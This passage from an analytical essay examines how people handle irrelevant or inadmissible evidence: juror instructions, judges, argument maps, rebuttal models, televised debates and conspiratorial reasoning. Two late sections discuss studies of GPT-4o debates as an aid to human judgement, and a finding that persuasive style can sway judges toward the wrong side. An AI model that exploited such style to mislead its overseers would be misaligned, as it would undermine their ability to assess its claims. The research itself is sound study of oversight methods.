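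In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart offer another explanation, which is that the details in the 1981 experiments made the person seem a less typical member of the category on which the prediction depended. For example, a hard-working student with an odd hobby seems less like a typical hard-working student. Details that fit the category should not have this effect, and might even strengthen the prediction.

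The results that fit the usual interpretation least well come from experiments with a correct answer. In *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues asked participants to estimate the likelihood ratios of simple visual evidence, then compared each estimate with the true figure. The same group published five experiments of this kind in 2020. Adding irrelevant evidence made people's estimates more moderate, but those estimates were fairly accurate, while the ones people made from the informative evidence alone were too high. The researchers suggested that people had assumed the missing evidence was similar to the evidence they saw. A filter that removed the irrelevant item would have made these participants less accurate.

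The basic dilution effect may also be less reliable than its fame suggests. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) published their plan in advance, repeated the grade-prediction task with 796 participants, and did not find the effect. Together with the large recent studies of moral judgement, this suggests that dilution occurs in some tasks but not others. The council has better reasons to cut irrelevant material, such as the time it takes up and the hostility it can arouse.

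Asking people to be more careful may not help them ignore irrelevant information. In a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, irrelevant information weakened the effect of relevant evidence more when participants expected to justify their predictions to someone else, apparently because they tried to take account of everything they had read.

### Telling jurors to disregard what they heard

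When a witness says something inadmissible, an American judge usually tells the jurors to ignore it, which Sklansky (2015) calls an "instruction to disregard", and the trial continues. Appeal courts generally presume that jurors follow the instruction.

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible. Objecting can also backfire. When one side contested evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute drew attention to the evidence, which had a significant effect on verdicts.

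Such instructions could reduce the effect without eliminating it. Sklansky argues that they probably do work, though imperfectly, and that an imperfect remedy may still be worth having.

Psychologists have several explanations for why jurors struggle to disregard inadmissible evidence. People who try not to think about something have to keep checking whether they are thinking about it, which can bring it back to mind, especially if they are busy with something else. Jurors may also resent a judge who limits what they may consider. And by the time the judge tells them to disregard the inadmissible evidence, they may have used it to interpret other evidence. For example, a juror who has heard that the defendant confessed may remember his nervousness as a sign of guilt, and will not necessarily revise this memory when the judge strikes out the confession. *Inadmissible Evidence* (2021) describes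 an experiment in which participants read about a trial, recommended a verdict and wrote an essay about the case. They rated the inadmissible evidence as important and included it in their essays.

Jurors may also think that obeying the judge would lead them to the wrong verdict. In 1997, Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave mock jurors a wiretap recording that the judge had ruled inadmissible. Some were told that the police had obtained it illegally, and others that it was unreliable. Those told it was illegal were more likely to convict. An illegal recording may be perfectly accurate, so a juror who wants to reach the truth has a reason to use it. An unreliable recording has a likelihood ratio closer to 1, so jurors should disregard it for the sake of accuracy as well as to follow the law.

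Most of the evidence in these studies was relevant, and judges had excluded it to protect a right or avoid prejudice, so the research shows only a limited amount about irrelevant arguments. People who cannot ignore a genuine confession may still be able to ignore an insult once somebody has explained why it proves nothing. But in a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, a legal explanation made jurors less likely to follow an instruction to disregard evidence.

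Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tried to improve on the bare instruction. Their mock jurors read about a man who had shot someone in a bar fight and claimed self-defence. The inadmissible evidence was an old conviction. The researchers tested four additions to the judge's instruction:

- At the start, jurors promised to disregard any inadmissible evidence.
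- Jurors gave advice to future jurors on how to disregard it.
- The judge explained that old convictions are less relevant than recent ones.
- The defence lawyer suggested that the prosecution had mentioned the conviction because its case was weak.

In the first study, 322 people each received one of the 16 possible combinations. No addition had a significant effect by itself. Of the 15 effects tested, only the interaction of all four was significant (p = .03), and the researchers took this as a reason to use the four together. This is a weak reason, because even if none of the additions did anything, at least one of 15 independent tests would come out significant about half the time. Also, a four-way interaction in this design compares jurors who received none, two or four of the additions with jurors who received one or three, rather than comparing all four with none.

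The second study tested the package directly on 624 people.

| What the mock jurors read | Number | Convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the old conviction | 161 | 43.5% |
| The conviction, with no objection | 152 | 44.7% |
| The conviction and an instruction to disregard it | 155 | 46.5% |
| The conviction, the instruction and all four additions | 156 | 37.2% |

The four groups did not differ significantly overall (p = .37). The package beat the bare instruction only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = .049). On an ordinary two-tailed test, p = .098.

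More importantly, there was hardly any bias to correct, because jurors who heard about the conviction without objection voted guilty only slightly more often than those who never heard of it. A remedy that made jurors disregard the conviction should have brought the rate of guilty votes to about 43.5 per cent. The package produced a rate 6 points lower, which may be due to chance or to general suspicion of the prosecution. The lawyer's remark that the prosecution's case was weak is an argument for acquittal, whether or not jurors disregard the conviction. Sandberg and colleagues say that the results show early promise but that the package is not ready to be used in law reform.

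### Sitting judges

Judges might find it easier than jurors to ignore inadmissible evidence, since they know why the rules exist and apply them every week. Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this in experiments published in 2005. They gave questionnaires to 265 sitting American judges at five conferences. Each questionnaire described several invented cases, which the judges decided as they would without a jury. For each case, only some of the judges saw a piece of inadmissible material.

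In one case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him over breakfast that he would get a producer's credit. Some judges also had to rule on whether the studio could use a tape of the consultant telling his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Conversations between clients and their lawyers are normally confidential, and most of these judges excluded the tape. Those who did then had to decide the case as if they had never heard it.

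The table compares judges who never saw the material with judges who saw it and had to disregard it, usually because they had just excluded it themselves. The figures for the confession come from a blog post, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011).

| Material to disregard | Decision | Never saw it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
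| Demand for $10 million in settlement talks | Average damages for a lost arm | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Consultant's talk with his lawyer | Ruled for the consultant | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted of sexual assault | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages for an injured arm | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
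| Drugs and a gun found in a car | Police had good enough grounds for a search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession taken after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The settlement demands, the taped conversation, the sexual history and the prosecution's broken promise had significant effects. The effect of the old fraud convictions was borderline (p = .075). Neither the results of the search nor the confession made a significant difference. Judicial experience did not reduce the material's influence.

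The last column leaves out judges who admitted the evidence, which could make the comparison unfair. The judges who excluded the sexual history, for example, may have viewed the case differently from those who admitted it. But in both cases, including the judges who admitted the evidence widens the gap with those who were never given it. Of all the judges who heard the tape, 27.8 per cent ruled for the consultant, and of all those who read about the sexual history, 16.7 per cent convicted. Both figures are calculated from the published counts.

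It is less clear why the judges did so well with the search. They had to decide whether a police officer had good grounds to search a car, knowing that he had found ten pounds of methamphetamine in it. People usually exaggerate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have rules of thumb for common situations, such as an officer who says he smelled drugs, which leave little room for the outcome to influence them. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. It had about an 87 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only a 20 per cent chance of detecting one of 10.

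If the rules of thumb explain the result, a council might do better to ask its members a narrow question with a familiar answer than to tell them to forget something. The engineer's origin is less likely to affect their answer to "Do the readings exceed the limit in the safety manual?" than their answer to "Is the bridge safe?"

### Keeping the material out

The judges who never saw the material show what exclusion would achieve. In the case of the lost arm, judges who had not heard a demand could not be influenced by one. The difference between the table's two columns is therefore an estimate of how much better it is to exclude material than to have judges try to disregard it, if "better" means deciding only on the evidence the law allows.

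Disregarding inadmissible evidence does not always lead to the right answer. The consultant admitted on the tape that he had never asked for the credit, yet 55.6 per cent of the judges who did not hear the tape ruled in his favour. The judges who heard it and failed to disregard it did better at getting the facts right. Courts exclude such evidence despite these errors because people would be less frank with their lawyers if what they said could be used in court. The woman's sexual history is closer to the kind of evidence that a filter for relevance should exclude. Some people think that a woman with a varied sexual past is more likely to have consented, while others think her complaint is more credible because she never made one about her earlier partners.

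Somebody also has to look at the material to decide whether to exclude it. In a jury trial, the judge can do this while the jury is out of the room. When the judge decides the case alone, the filter is meant to protect the same person who applies it. Several judges in the experiment saw this problem and wrote on their questionnaires that they would withdraw from the case. A council can separate the two roles more easily by having the clerk, who has no vote, read the submissions before the councillors do.

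Keeping evidence from mock jurors helps only if the evidence would have influenced them. In Sandberg and colleagues' second study, the conviction rate differed by about one percentage point between jurors who didn't hear about the old conviction and those who heard about it unchallenged. Steblay and colleagues' combined results suggest that so small an effect is unusual, but a judge cannot tell in advance which evidence would not have influenced jurors.

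### Argument maps

Another approach leaves the irrelevant material in view and gives people a method for noticing it. An argument map is a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for it in boxes underneath, joined by lines. Objections are attached below the boxes they dispute. Premises that support a claim only in combination share a line.

Drawing an argument map forces people to say where each remark belongs. To attach "the engineer is an outsider" as an objection to "the bridge is unsafe", someone has to supply the premise that connects them, perhaps "outsiders misread gauges". The premise looks foolish once it is written in its own box, but a councillor listening to applause might never have noticed that the argument needed it.

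Simon Cullen, Judith Fan and colleagues (2018) evaluated this kind of training in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*. First-year students at Princeton University spent a semester in small seminars, where they mapped arguments from philosophical texts in groups and received frequent feedback. Before and after the course, they answered logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Their scores improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those of a comparison group at the same university, a large effect for a single course. Their essays also showed a better understanding of the arguments they discussed.

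The students had not been assigned to the seminars at random, so those who took them may have been keener to improve. The training also included a lot of practice and attention from teachers, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the diagrams. The students got better at reasoning on a test and in essays, about arguments that mostly gave them no reason to take sides. Nobody measured whether they became less biased about questions they cared about, or whether they reached better verdicts. A council could not send its members on a semester's course before voting on a bridge, but a clerk with such training could map the arguments for them.

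### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who worked for the CIA, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop intelligence analysts from looking only for evidence that fits their favourite explanation. An analyst lists all the plausible hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. She marks whether each item is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and sets aside as irrelevant any item that fits all the hypotheses equally well. She then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

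Setting aside evidence that is consistent with every hypothesis is meant to filter out evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1, but consistency is a crude test for that. In the invented example, 90 per cent of safe bridges and 40 per cent of unsafe ones get a clean report. A clean report is quite possible in either case, so an analyst could mark it as consistent with both hypotheses and set it aside, although its likelihood ratio is 2.25. If she did this with three independent clean reports, she would stay at a probability of 0.70 that the bridge is safe when she should have moved to 0.96.

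Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method in 2019 by randomly assigning 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not. The analysts weighed several hypotheses in a task that had a correct answer in terms of probability. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced their bias towards one hypothesis was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

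In a related comparison by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami (2018), analysts who had just learned the method were better than untrained colleagues at judging how useful each piece of information was, but slightly less accurate about the probabilities of the hypotheses. Sorting evidence by relevance therefore did not make people better at combining what was left. The researchers reduced the average error by 61 per cent with a purely statistical correction, adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaging them across analysts.

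In a later trial, published in 2020, Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 participants evidence from sources of varying reliability, because real intelligence is often unreliable and defenders of the method could say it is designed for such conditions. Participants who used the method gave probabilities that were no more coherent than those of participants who used no method. They also tended to weigh evidence by how well it fitted one hypothesis without properly considering how well it fitted the other, the mistake that the table of hypotheses was supposed to prevent.

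### Giving reasons on both sides

The simplest structured method is to ask people to write down reasons for and against before they decide. For *Giving Reasons Pro Et Contra as a Debiasing Technique*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2016) posted a short case to all 667 professional judges in Sweden's municipal courts and received 239 answers. They also got answers from 372 lay judges, ordinary citizens appointed to sit alongside professional judges.

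In the case, Sebastian is on trial for assault outside a cinema and says that he acted in self-defence. A witness named Tony had served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. Participants said whether this conviction counted against Tony's credibility not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly. Before answering, some had to give reasons why it would affect his credibility and why it would not. For example, they wrote that he had shown he was willing to break the law, or that he was testifying under oath.

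| Group | Number | Conviction does not matter | Somewhat | Clearly or strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judges, no reasons | 143 | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Professional judges, reasons | 96 | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| Lay judges, no reasons | 201 | 63% | 30% | 7% |
| Lay judges, reasons | 171 | 61% | 30% | 8% |

Professional judges who gave reasons put slightly less weight on the conviction, as the researchers had hoped. Seven of the professional judges who gave no reasons thought the conviction counted clearly or strongly against Tony, while none of those who gave reasons did. Lay judges who gave reasons put slightly more weight on the conviction. Neither effect was statistically significant. Zenker and colleagues put the probability that giving reasons reduced the weight of the conviction at 87 per cent for professional judges and 38 per cent for lay judges. The second figure is close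 enough to 50 per cent that it is hardly evidence of harm. It was much clearer that lay judges gave the conviction more weight than professional judges did, with a probability above 99 per cent.

Participants could also choose whether to return the questionnaire. Writing out reasons takes time, so busy or impatient judges may have been less willing to return the version that asked for them. If the researchers sent out equal numbers of each version, the smaller number of replies with reasons suggests that this happened, and the two groups of judges may have differed before they answered.

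The technique also had little bias to correct, because most participants already thought the conviction didn't matter. Zenker and colleagues point out that an effect this small would not be significant even if every municipal judge in the country took part. They recommend testing the technique on cases that provoke a stronger bias.

The researchers had not fixed a correct answer in advance, and treated giving the conviction less weight as an improvement. In a published commentary, the argumentation scholar Fabrizio Macagno questions this. American courts allow lawyers to use some past convictions to challenge a witness's honesty, so the conviction may deserve a little weight. The case also leaves out whether Tony knew Sebastian or the victim. Asking a lay judge for reasons may prompt her to imagine that Tony is covering for a violent friend, which would give her a reason to doubt him. Macagno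 suggests telling participants that Tony had never met either man, to show whether they were reacting to the conviction or to a story they had built around it.

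## Letting the other side answer

The council could give the engineer five minutes to answer the resident, instead of using a clerk or banning irrelevant remarks. If he says she misread a gauge, she can produce the calibration record. If he calls her an outsider, she can ask what that has to do with the cracks. Nobody decides in advance what the councillors may hear, so there is no risk of excluding good evidence by mistake, as there is with a filter that excludes evidence. Rebuttal works as a filter only if the councillors give less weight to arguments that the other side has answered well.

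The value of letting the other side answer depends on three assumptions. First, flaws must be easier to expose than to hide. A misread gauge on a bridge is easy to expose if anyone can check it, but not if only the engineer has been under the bridge. Second, both sides must be about equally able, or the decision-maker may learn only who speaks better. In Gorgias's imagined contest for the post of physician, the doctor is free to answer the orator and still loses. Third, the decision-maker must recognise a flaw once it is pointed out.

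In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court treated testimony from an opposing expert as an effective safeguard against bad science, according to Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*. An experiment published in 2008 tested this with mock jurors who read a trial transcript. The defence's expert relied on either sound or flawed research, and in some versions a prosecution expert answered him. The answer made jurors sceptical of both kinds of research, whereas an effective filter would have hurt the flawed research more. Jurors who read it convicted more often even if the defence expert's research was sound. It made no difference whether the prosecution expert discussed the other expert's methods.

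A later experiment with 155 mock jurors was more encouraging. More jurors voted not guilty after an opposing expert explained the limits of invalid testimony about hair comparison. A judge's instructions had no such effect. But because the hair comparison testimony was invalid, general suspicion of experts would also have produced more not-guilty votes.

Opponents have little reason to attack only real flaws. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* cites a study in which 95 per cent of attorneys said they would ask the judge to exclude the other side's expert, whether or not the evidence was valid. If lawyers object to good and bad evidence equally often, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a judge can learn only from its content.

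### What a reply reveals

Suppose two television channels each have a fixed schedule for the five weekdays, and an expert has written a report for each day on which channel is better. Your opponent quotes Tuesday's report, which favours channel A. You have time to quote only one report in reply, and both Wednesday's and Thursday's favour channel B. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked 58 students in Tel Aviv which reply was better, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday's report. They asked another 38 students how to answer evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok. Half chose evidence of improvement in Manila, while Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels were each chosen by 21 per cent or fewer.

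The economists Glazer and Rubinstein argue that these preferences may be sensible, even though Thursday's report is as informative as Wednesday's. A speaker who answers Tuesday's report with Thursday's seems to admit that Wednesday's is against him. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, a later account of the same work, describes a similar result with musicians in a band. About 66 per cent of students thought the best answer to praise for the player on the far left was criticism of the player next to him, rather than of one further along.

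Their model shows how a listener can use such admissions. It has five facts, say the conditions of five piers under the bridge. Each pier is equally likely to be cracked or sound, whatever the condition of the others, and the council should close the bridge if at least three are cracked. The engineer wants to close the bridge and the resident wants to keep it open. Both know the condition of every pier, but the council doesn't know the condition of any. Neither side can fake a photograph. The engineer shows a photograph of one cracked pier, and the resident answers with a photograph of one sound pier.

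The council has to decide which replies are good enough to keep the bridge open. This is one of the best possible rules:

| Cracked pier the engineer shows | Sound pier the resident must show to win |
|---|---|
| Pier 1 | Pier 2 |
| Pier 2 | Pier 3 or pier 5 |
| Pier 3 | Pier 4 |
| Pier 4 | Pier 2 or pier 5 |
| Pier 5 | Pier 1 or pier 4 |

Suppose the engineer shows pier 1 and the resident answers with pier 3. The photographs alone show that one pier is cracked and one is sound, so the chance that at least three are cracked is still 1/2. But the resident knew that only pier 2 would win, and he would have shown it if it had been sound. The council can therefore infer that pier 2 is cracked. Closing the bridge is then right unless piers 4 and 5 are both sound, so the chance that it is right rises to 3/4.

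If he had answered with pier 2, the chance would have been only 1/5, partly because the engineer's choice is also evidence. If she had had a pier that he could not answer, she would have started with that one instead.

The five piers have 32 possible combinations of cracked and sound, and the rule gives the wrong verdict in three of them. The council wrongly closes the bridge if only piers 1 and 2 are cracked, or only piers 3 and 4. It wrongly keeps the bridge open if only piers 1, 3 and 5 are cracked. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule for a debate of this form leads to fewer mistakes.

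They also prove that under any of the best rules, the strength of some arguments depends on who uses them first. In the table, the engineer wins if she shows pier 1 and the resident answers with pier 3, and she also wins if they swap photographs. Neither photograph is stronger evidence than the other. The resident's reply fails both times because of what he did not show.

The model also measures the value of a right of reply. The table below compares three kinds of debate, each limited to two arguments.

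| Who speaks | Fewest possible wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One side gives two arguments | 4 |
| Both sides give one argument at the same time | 5 |
| One side gives an argument and the other replies | 3 |

Hearing a reply therefore reduces the error rate only slightly, from 12.5 per cent to 9.4 per cent, and even that requires a rule that nobody would find natural. If the council simply required the resident to answer with a neighbouring pier, it would reach five wrong verdicts. It would reach four if it heard only the engineer and asked her for two cracked piers from the same part of the bridge, either the first three piers or the last two.

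A reply is much more useful when the first speaker can make claims without proving them. Suppose the engineer names three piers that she says are cracked, and the resident wins if he can show that one of them is sound. If three piers are cracked, she can name them and he has no answer. If fewer are cracked, at least one of the three she names must be sound, and he can defeat her claim with one photograph of it. The council never makes a mistake, although it sees at most one photograph. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this procedure only briefly, because they wanted to study how arguments answer one another, but it is the clearest case of rebuttal filtering out false claims.

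The procedure works because the resident knows which pier is sound and can prove it. He might not be able to disprove the claim that outsiders look down on the town. Inferences from silence also depend on what the speaker knows. If the resident never saw pier 2, the council would be wrong to treat his silence about it as an admission.

Where speakers do know the evidence, even an irrelevant reply can be informative, because it can show that they had nothing better to say. The resident's insult about the engineer's origin had a likelihood ratio of 1 earlier because he would have made it whether or not the bridge was safe. Now suppose the council allows him one reply to the engineer's report, and he will insult the engineer only if he has no good evidence. Suppose also, using invented figures, that he would lack such evidence for 80 per cent of unsafe bridges and 30 per cent of safe ones. His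 insult then has a ratio of 80 / 30, or about 2.7, in favour of the bridge being unsafe, and the council should raise its probability that the bridge is unsafe from 0.72 to 0.87.

The form of a debate can also favour one side. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler studied a model in which each option has arguments for and against it. Arguments against an option did more to settle the debate than arguments for one. Some objections decided the debate in favour of the status quo even though they applied to both the status quo and a comprehensive reform.

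### Thirty-seven debates on Danish television

Real speakers can do more than show photographs. Between 1975 and 1985, Danish television broadcast 37 one-hour debates called *Town Parliament*, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 18. Two debaters on opposite sides each questioned three witnesses for four minutes apiece, and the opponent then cross-examined each witness for three minutes. The audience was a random sample of about a hundred citizens of Silkeborg, a town that usually voted much like the rest of the country. The audience voted in secret after the opening statements and again at the end.

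Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, looked for what distinguished the debaters who gained more votes than their opponents. They had recordings of 31 of the debates. For each feature, they counted wins and losses in debates where only one side had the feature or one side clearly had more of it, leaving out ties.

| What the debater or team did | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
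| Ended the questioning of witnesses on a point of their own | 19 | 2 |
| Said explicitly that their claim was a limited one | 12 | 3 |
| Built the closing speech on one main reason | 11 | 3 |
| Had a witness describe a relevant and weighty case at first hand | 9 | 2 |
| Used firm gestures to stress key points | 13 | 2 |
| Spoke in a monotonous voice | 1 | 10 |
| Got more laughs than the opponent | 6 | 14 |
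| Used more statistics than the opponent | 4 | 7 |
| Accused the opponent of a hidden agenda | 2 | 7 |
| Relied more on abstract principles than the opponent | 0 | 10 |

Kock and colleagues conclude that these audiences voted for evidence and thoughtful reasoning. Some of the results support this conclusion. The same premises support a limited claim better than a sweeping one, so limiting a claim improves the argument. Debaters who accused an opponent of a hidden agenda mostly lost. But general hostility made no clear difference, since four of the eight teams that were more hostile than their opponents won.

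Other results suggest that the audience rewarded confident delivery, including gestures and tone of voice, and having the last word with a witness. None of these has any bearing on whether 18-year-olds should vote. Statistics did not help, although they are often better evidence than a single case. Of the five debaters who called witnesses who were neutral or supported the other side, four lost.

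The debates changed people's minds. In the 20 debates with detailed records, about 10 in every 100 people were undecided at the first vote, and about eight of them took a side by the end. Of the 90 or so who started with an opinion, about nine switched sides and two became undecided. That is a lot of change for an hour of television. Debaters also gained more by converting an opponent's supporter than by winning an undecided voter, because a conversion also took a vote from the other side.

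The study cannot show how much of this was due to rebuttal, because no comparable audience heard only one side. The questions had no known answers, so nobody can say whether the votes moved towards the truth. The debaters also chose how to argue, and a debater with strong evidence may find it easier to speak with energy and finish on a good point. If so, the evidence could have won the votes and the last word might have added nothing.

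The researchers also knew who had won when they classified the debaters, which matters most for judgements such as whether a witness's story was relevant. The 22 debaters who devoted a whole testimony to a first-hand case did only slightly better than average. The record of nine wins and two losses appeared after the researchers left out five of them whose cases seemed to have obvious problems of relevance or weight. Kock and colleagues tested dozens of features without starting from a particular hypothesis, and they warn that their p-values only describe how well the data fit a pattern. A record of 19 wins and two losses is unlikely to be luck, but several of the smaller differences could be. The researchers also note that Danish audiences of that period may have disliked conflict more than other audiences do.

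### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and judges whose prior beliefs they had measured. They selected 68 judges from 650 Americans who completed a survey. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

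The judges assessed factual claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true and how confident they were. In the debate condition, two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the other condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, but the judges could not read the sources themselves. Afterwards the judges answered again.

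Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after one-sided advice, with 448 sessions in each condition. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the published figures, show how often judges corrected a wrong first answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

| Judges and format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
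|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 43% | 13% |
| Mainstream, one adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% | 42% | 36% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 46% | 17% |
| Sceptical, one adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% | 49% | 25% |

Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after one-sided advice among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptics, though the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The gaps differ because a single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. This contrast between the groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

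Rebuttal seems to have protected judges from bad arguments more than it made them readier to accept good ones. As the last two columns show, judges corrected about the same share of their wrong answers in both conditions, but they abandoned far fewer right answers after a debate. When judges abandoned a right answer after one-sided advice, the adviser had usually argued against it. In a debate, someone would also have defended it.

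Debate also improved the match between judges' confidence and their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. A judge who was always 50 per cent confident would score 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while one-sided advice worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when more than 80 per cent sure.

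The comparison between the two conditions has a serious weakness. All 68 judges did the one-sided sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from the judges' extra practice and the way they were selected. The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent does not depend on comparing the two conditions, but it may partly reflect the extra time to think, since no control group spent another ten minutes just thinking about the claims.

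The study is also a weaker test of bias than its choice of judges suggests. Before the debates, the two groups were within about three points of each other in accuracy. If belief bias had strongly affected their first answers, the gap should have been much larger, at least if the true answers mostly favoured one side. Many of the claims were probably too technical for people to judge from their general view of the pandemic. Somebody who distrusts masks could easily accept that cloth ones work badly. The debates helped people with opposing beliefs judge facts they were unsure about, but those people might have been more resistant to a claim that threatened their beliefs more directly.

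Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. It chose the correct answer in 69.8 per cent of debates, about as often as the human judges. When the researchers gave both GPT-4o and the debaters a participant's background and beliefs, its accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent. This is weak evidence about whether people would benefit from similarly personalised debates, because some of the answers may have been in the model's training data.

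### When one side argues more persuasively

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that a persuasive style shifted the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

This is compatible with the improvement that Rahman and colleagues found, because people can learn from a debate and still be swayed by style. Rahman and colleagues compared people's answers before and after hearing both sides, whereas Liu and colleagues compared debates in which one side had a stylistic advantage with debates in which neither did.

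The experiments also differed in how evenly they matched the two sides. Rahman and colleagues used the same model for both, so neither side was systematically the better speaker. Any advantage in style should have roughly cancelled out over hundreds of sessions, so the evidence could determine the outcome. If only one side uses a persuasive style, its advantage doesn't cancel out.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter, though it combines figures from different tasks. Suppose judges are right 70.1 per cent of the time after an evenly matched debate, and a persuasive style shifts verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Accuracy rises to 78.7 per cent if the side that is right uses the style, and falls to 61.5 per cent if the side that is wrong uses it. When each case is equally common, the average is still 70.1 per cent. But if only the wrong side ever uses the style, judges are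 slightly less accurate than the 63.2 per cent they managed before hearing either side.

The simulated scientists in the earlier model did better when both theories had supporters who could find objections, but they all argued equally well. In the town hall, the engineer may have the evidence, while the resident may have spent twenty years making speeches. Five minutes to reply lets the engineer expose a bad argument, but it does not make her as persuasive as the resident.

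## Conspiratorial reasoning

If a speaker claims that someone forged the engineer's readings, the engineer can respond by giving her gauge and its log to an independent laboratory. But if the laboratory finds no tampering, the speaker may say that the forgers control the laboratory too. A right of reply does little against someone who treats every answer as more evidence of the plot.

Conspiratorial reasoning treats missing or contrary evidence as the work of the conspirators. It differs from believing in a conspiracy, which may be reasonable. In 1972, burglars with links to President Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, and the White House tried to hide the connection. People who believed this in 1974 had tapes and sworn testimony as evidence. Someone who was sure of a White House plot in 1971 because they took the lack of newspaper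 coverage as a sign of a cover-up would have been right by luck.

### Judging theories one at a time

Philosophers called particularists think we should judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, while generalists think we have reason to distrust such theories as a class. Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, defends particularism. Particularists usually define a conspiracy theory as any theory that explains an event by a conspiracy. By that definition, the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which a group of terrorists plotted in secret, is a conspiracy theory, and anyone who rejected the whole class would have to reject it.

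Quassim Cassam avoids this problem by using the term more narrowly. In *Conspiracy Theories* (2019), he capitalizes it and applies it to speculative, amateurish theories that contradict the accepted account. He argues that their real function is to promote a political agenda. Such a theory occasionally turns out to be true, but he thinks it usually isn't sensible to believe one. The many real conspiracies in history books don't count against his view, because most were never Conspiracy Theories in his sense.

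Dentith replies that, in that case, Cassam has criticised only some conspiracy theories, which a particularist can accept. General criticisms become useful guidelines for examining a particular theory. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, argue that the dispute as it stands is merely verbal, since each side is right given what it means by "conspiracy theory". Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that hardly anyone accepts the label "generalist".

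We still need to decide how to treat a theory before examining its evidence. Patrick Stokes, in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*, argues that the history of conspiracy accusations can give us reasons to reject some types of claim, though further evidence could outweigh those reasons. For example, a story about a secret group of Jewish bankers repeats an old and false accusation against an out-group. This seems a good reason to give the story a low prior, but, as with continental drift, it isn't a reason to ignore evidence.

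### Keeley's argument from growing distrust

In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) looks for features that distinguish unwarranted conspiracy theories from warranted ones. Unwarranted theories contradict an official account, allege sinister motives and well-guarded secrets, connect seemingly unrelated events, and rely on "errant data", which are facts that the official account leaves unexplained or that seem to contradict it. But so do warranted theories about Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, in which American officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the money to fund Nicaraguan rebels. Keeley concludes that no set of such features can separate the two kinds of theory in advance.

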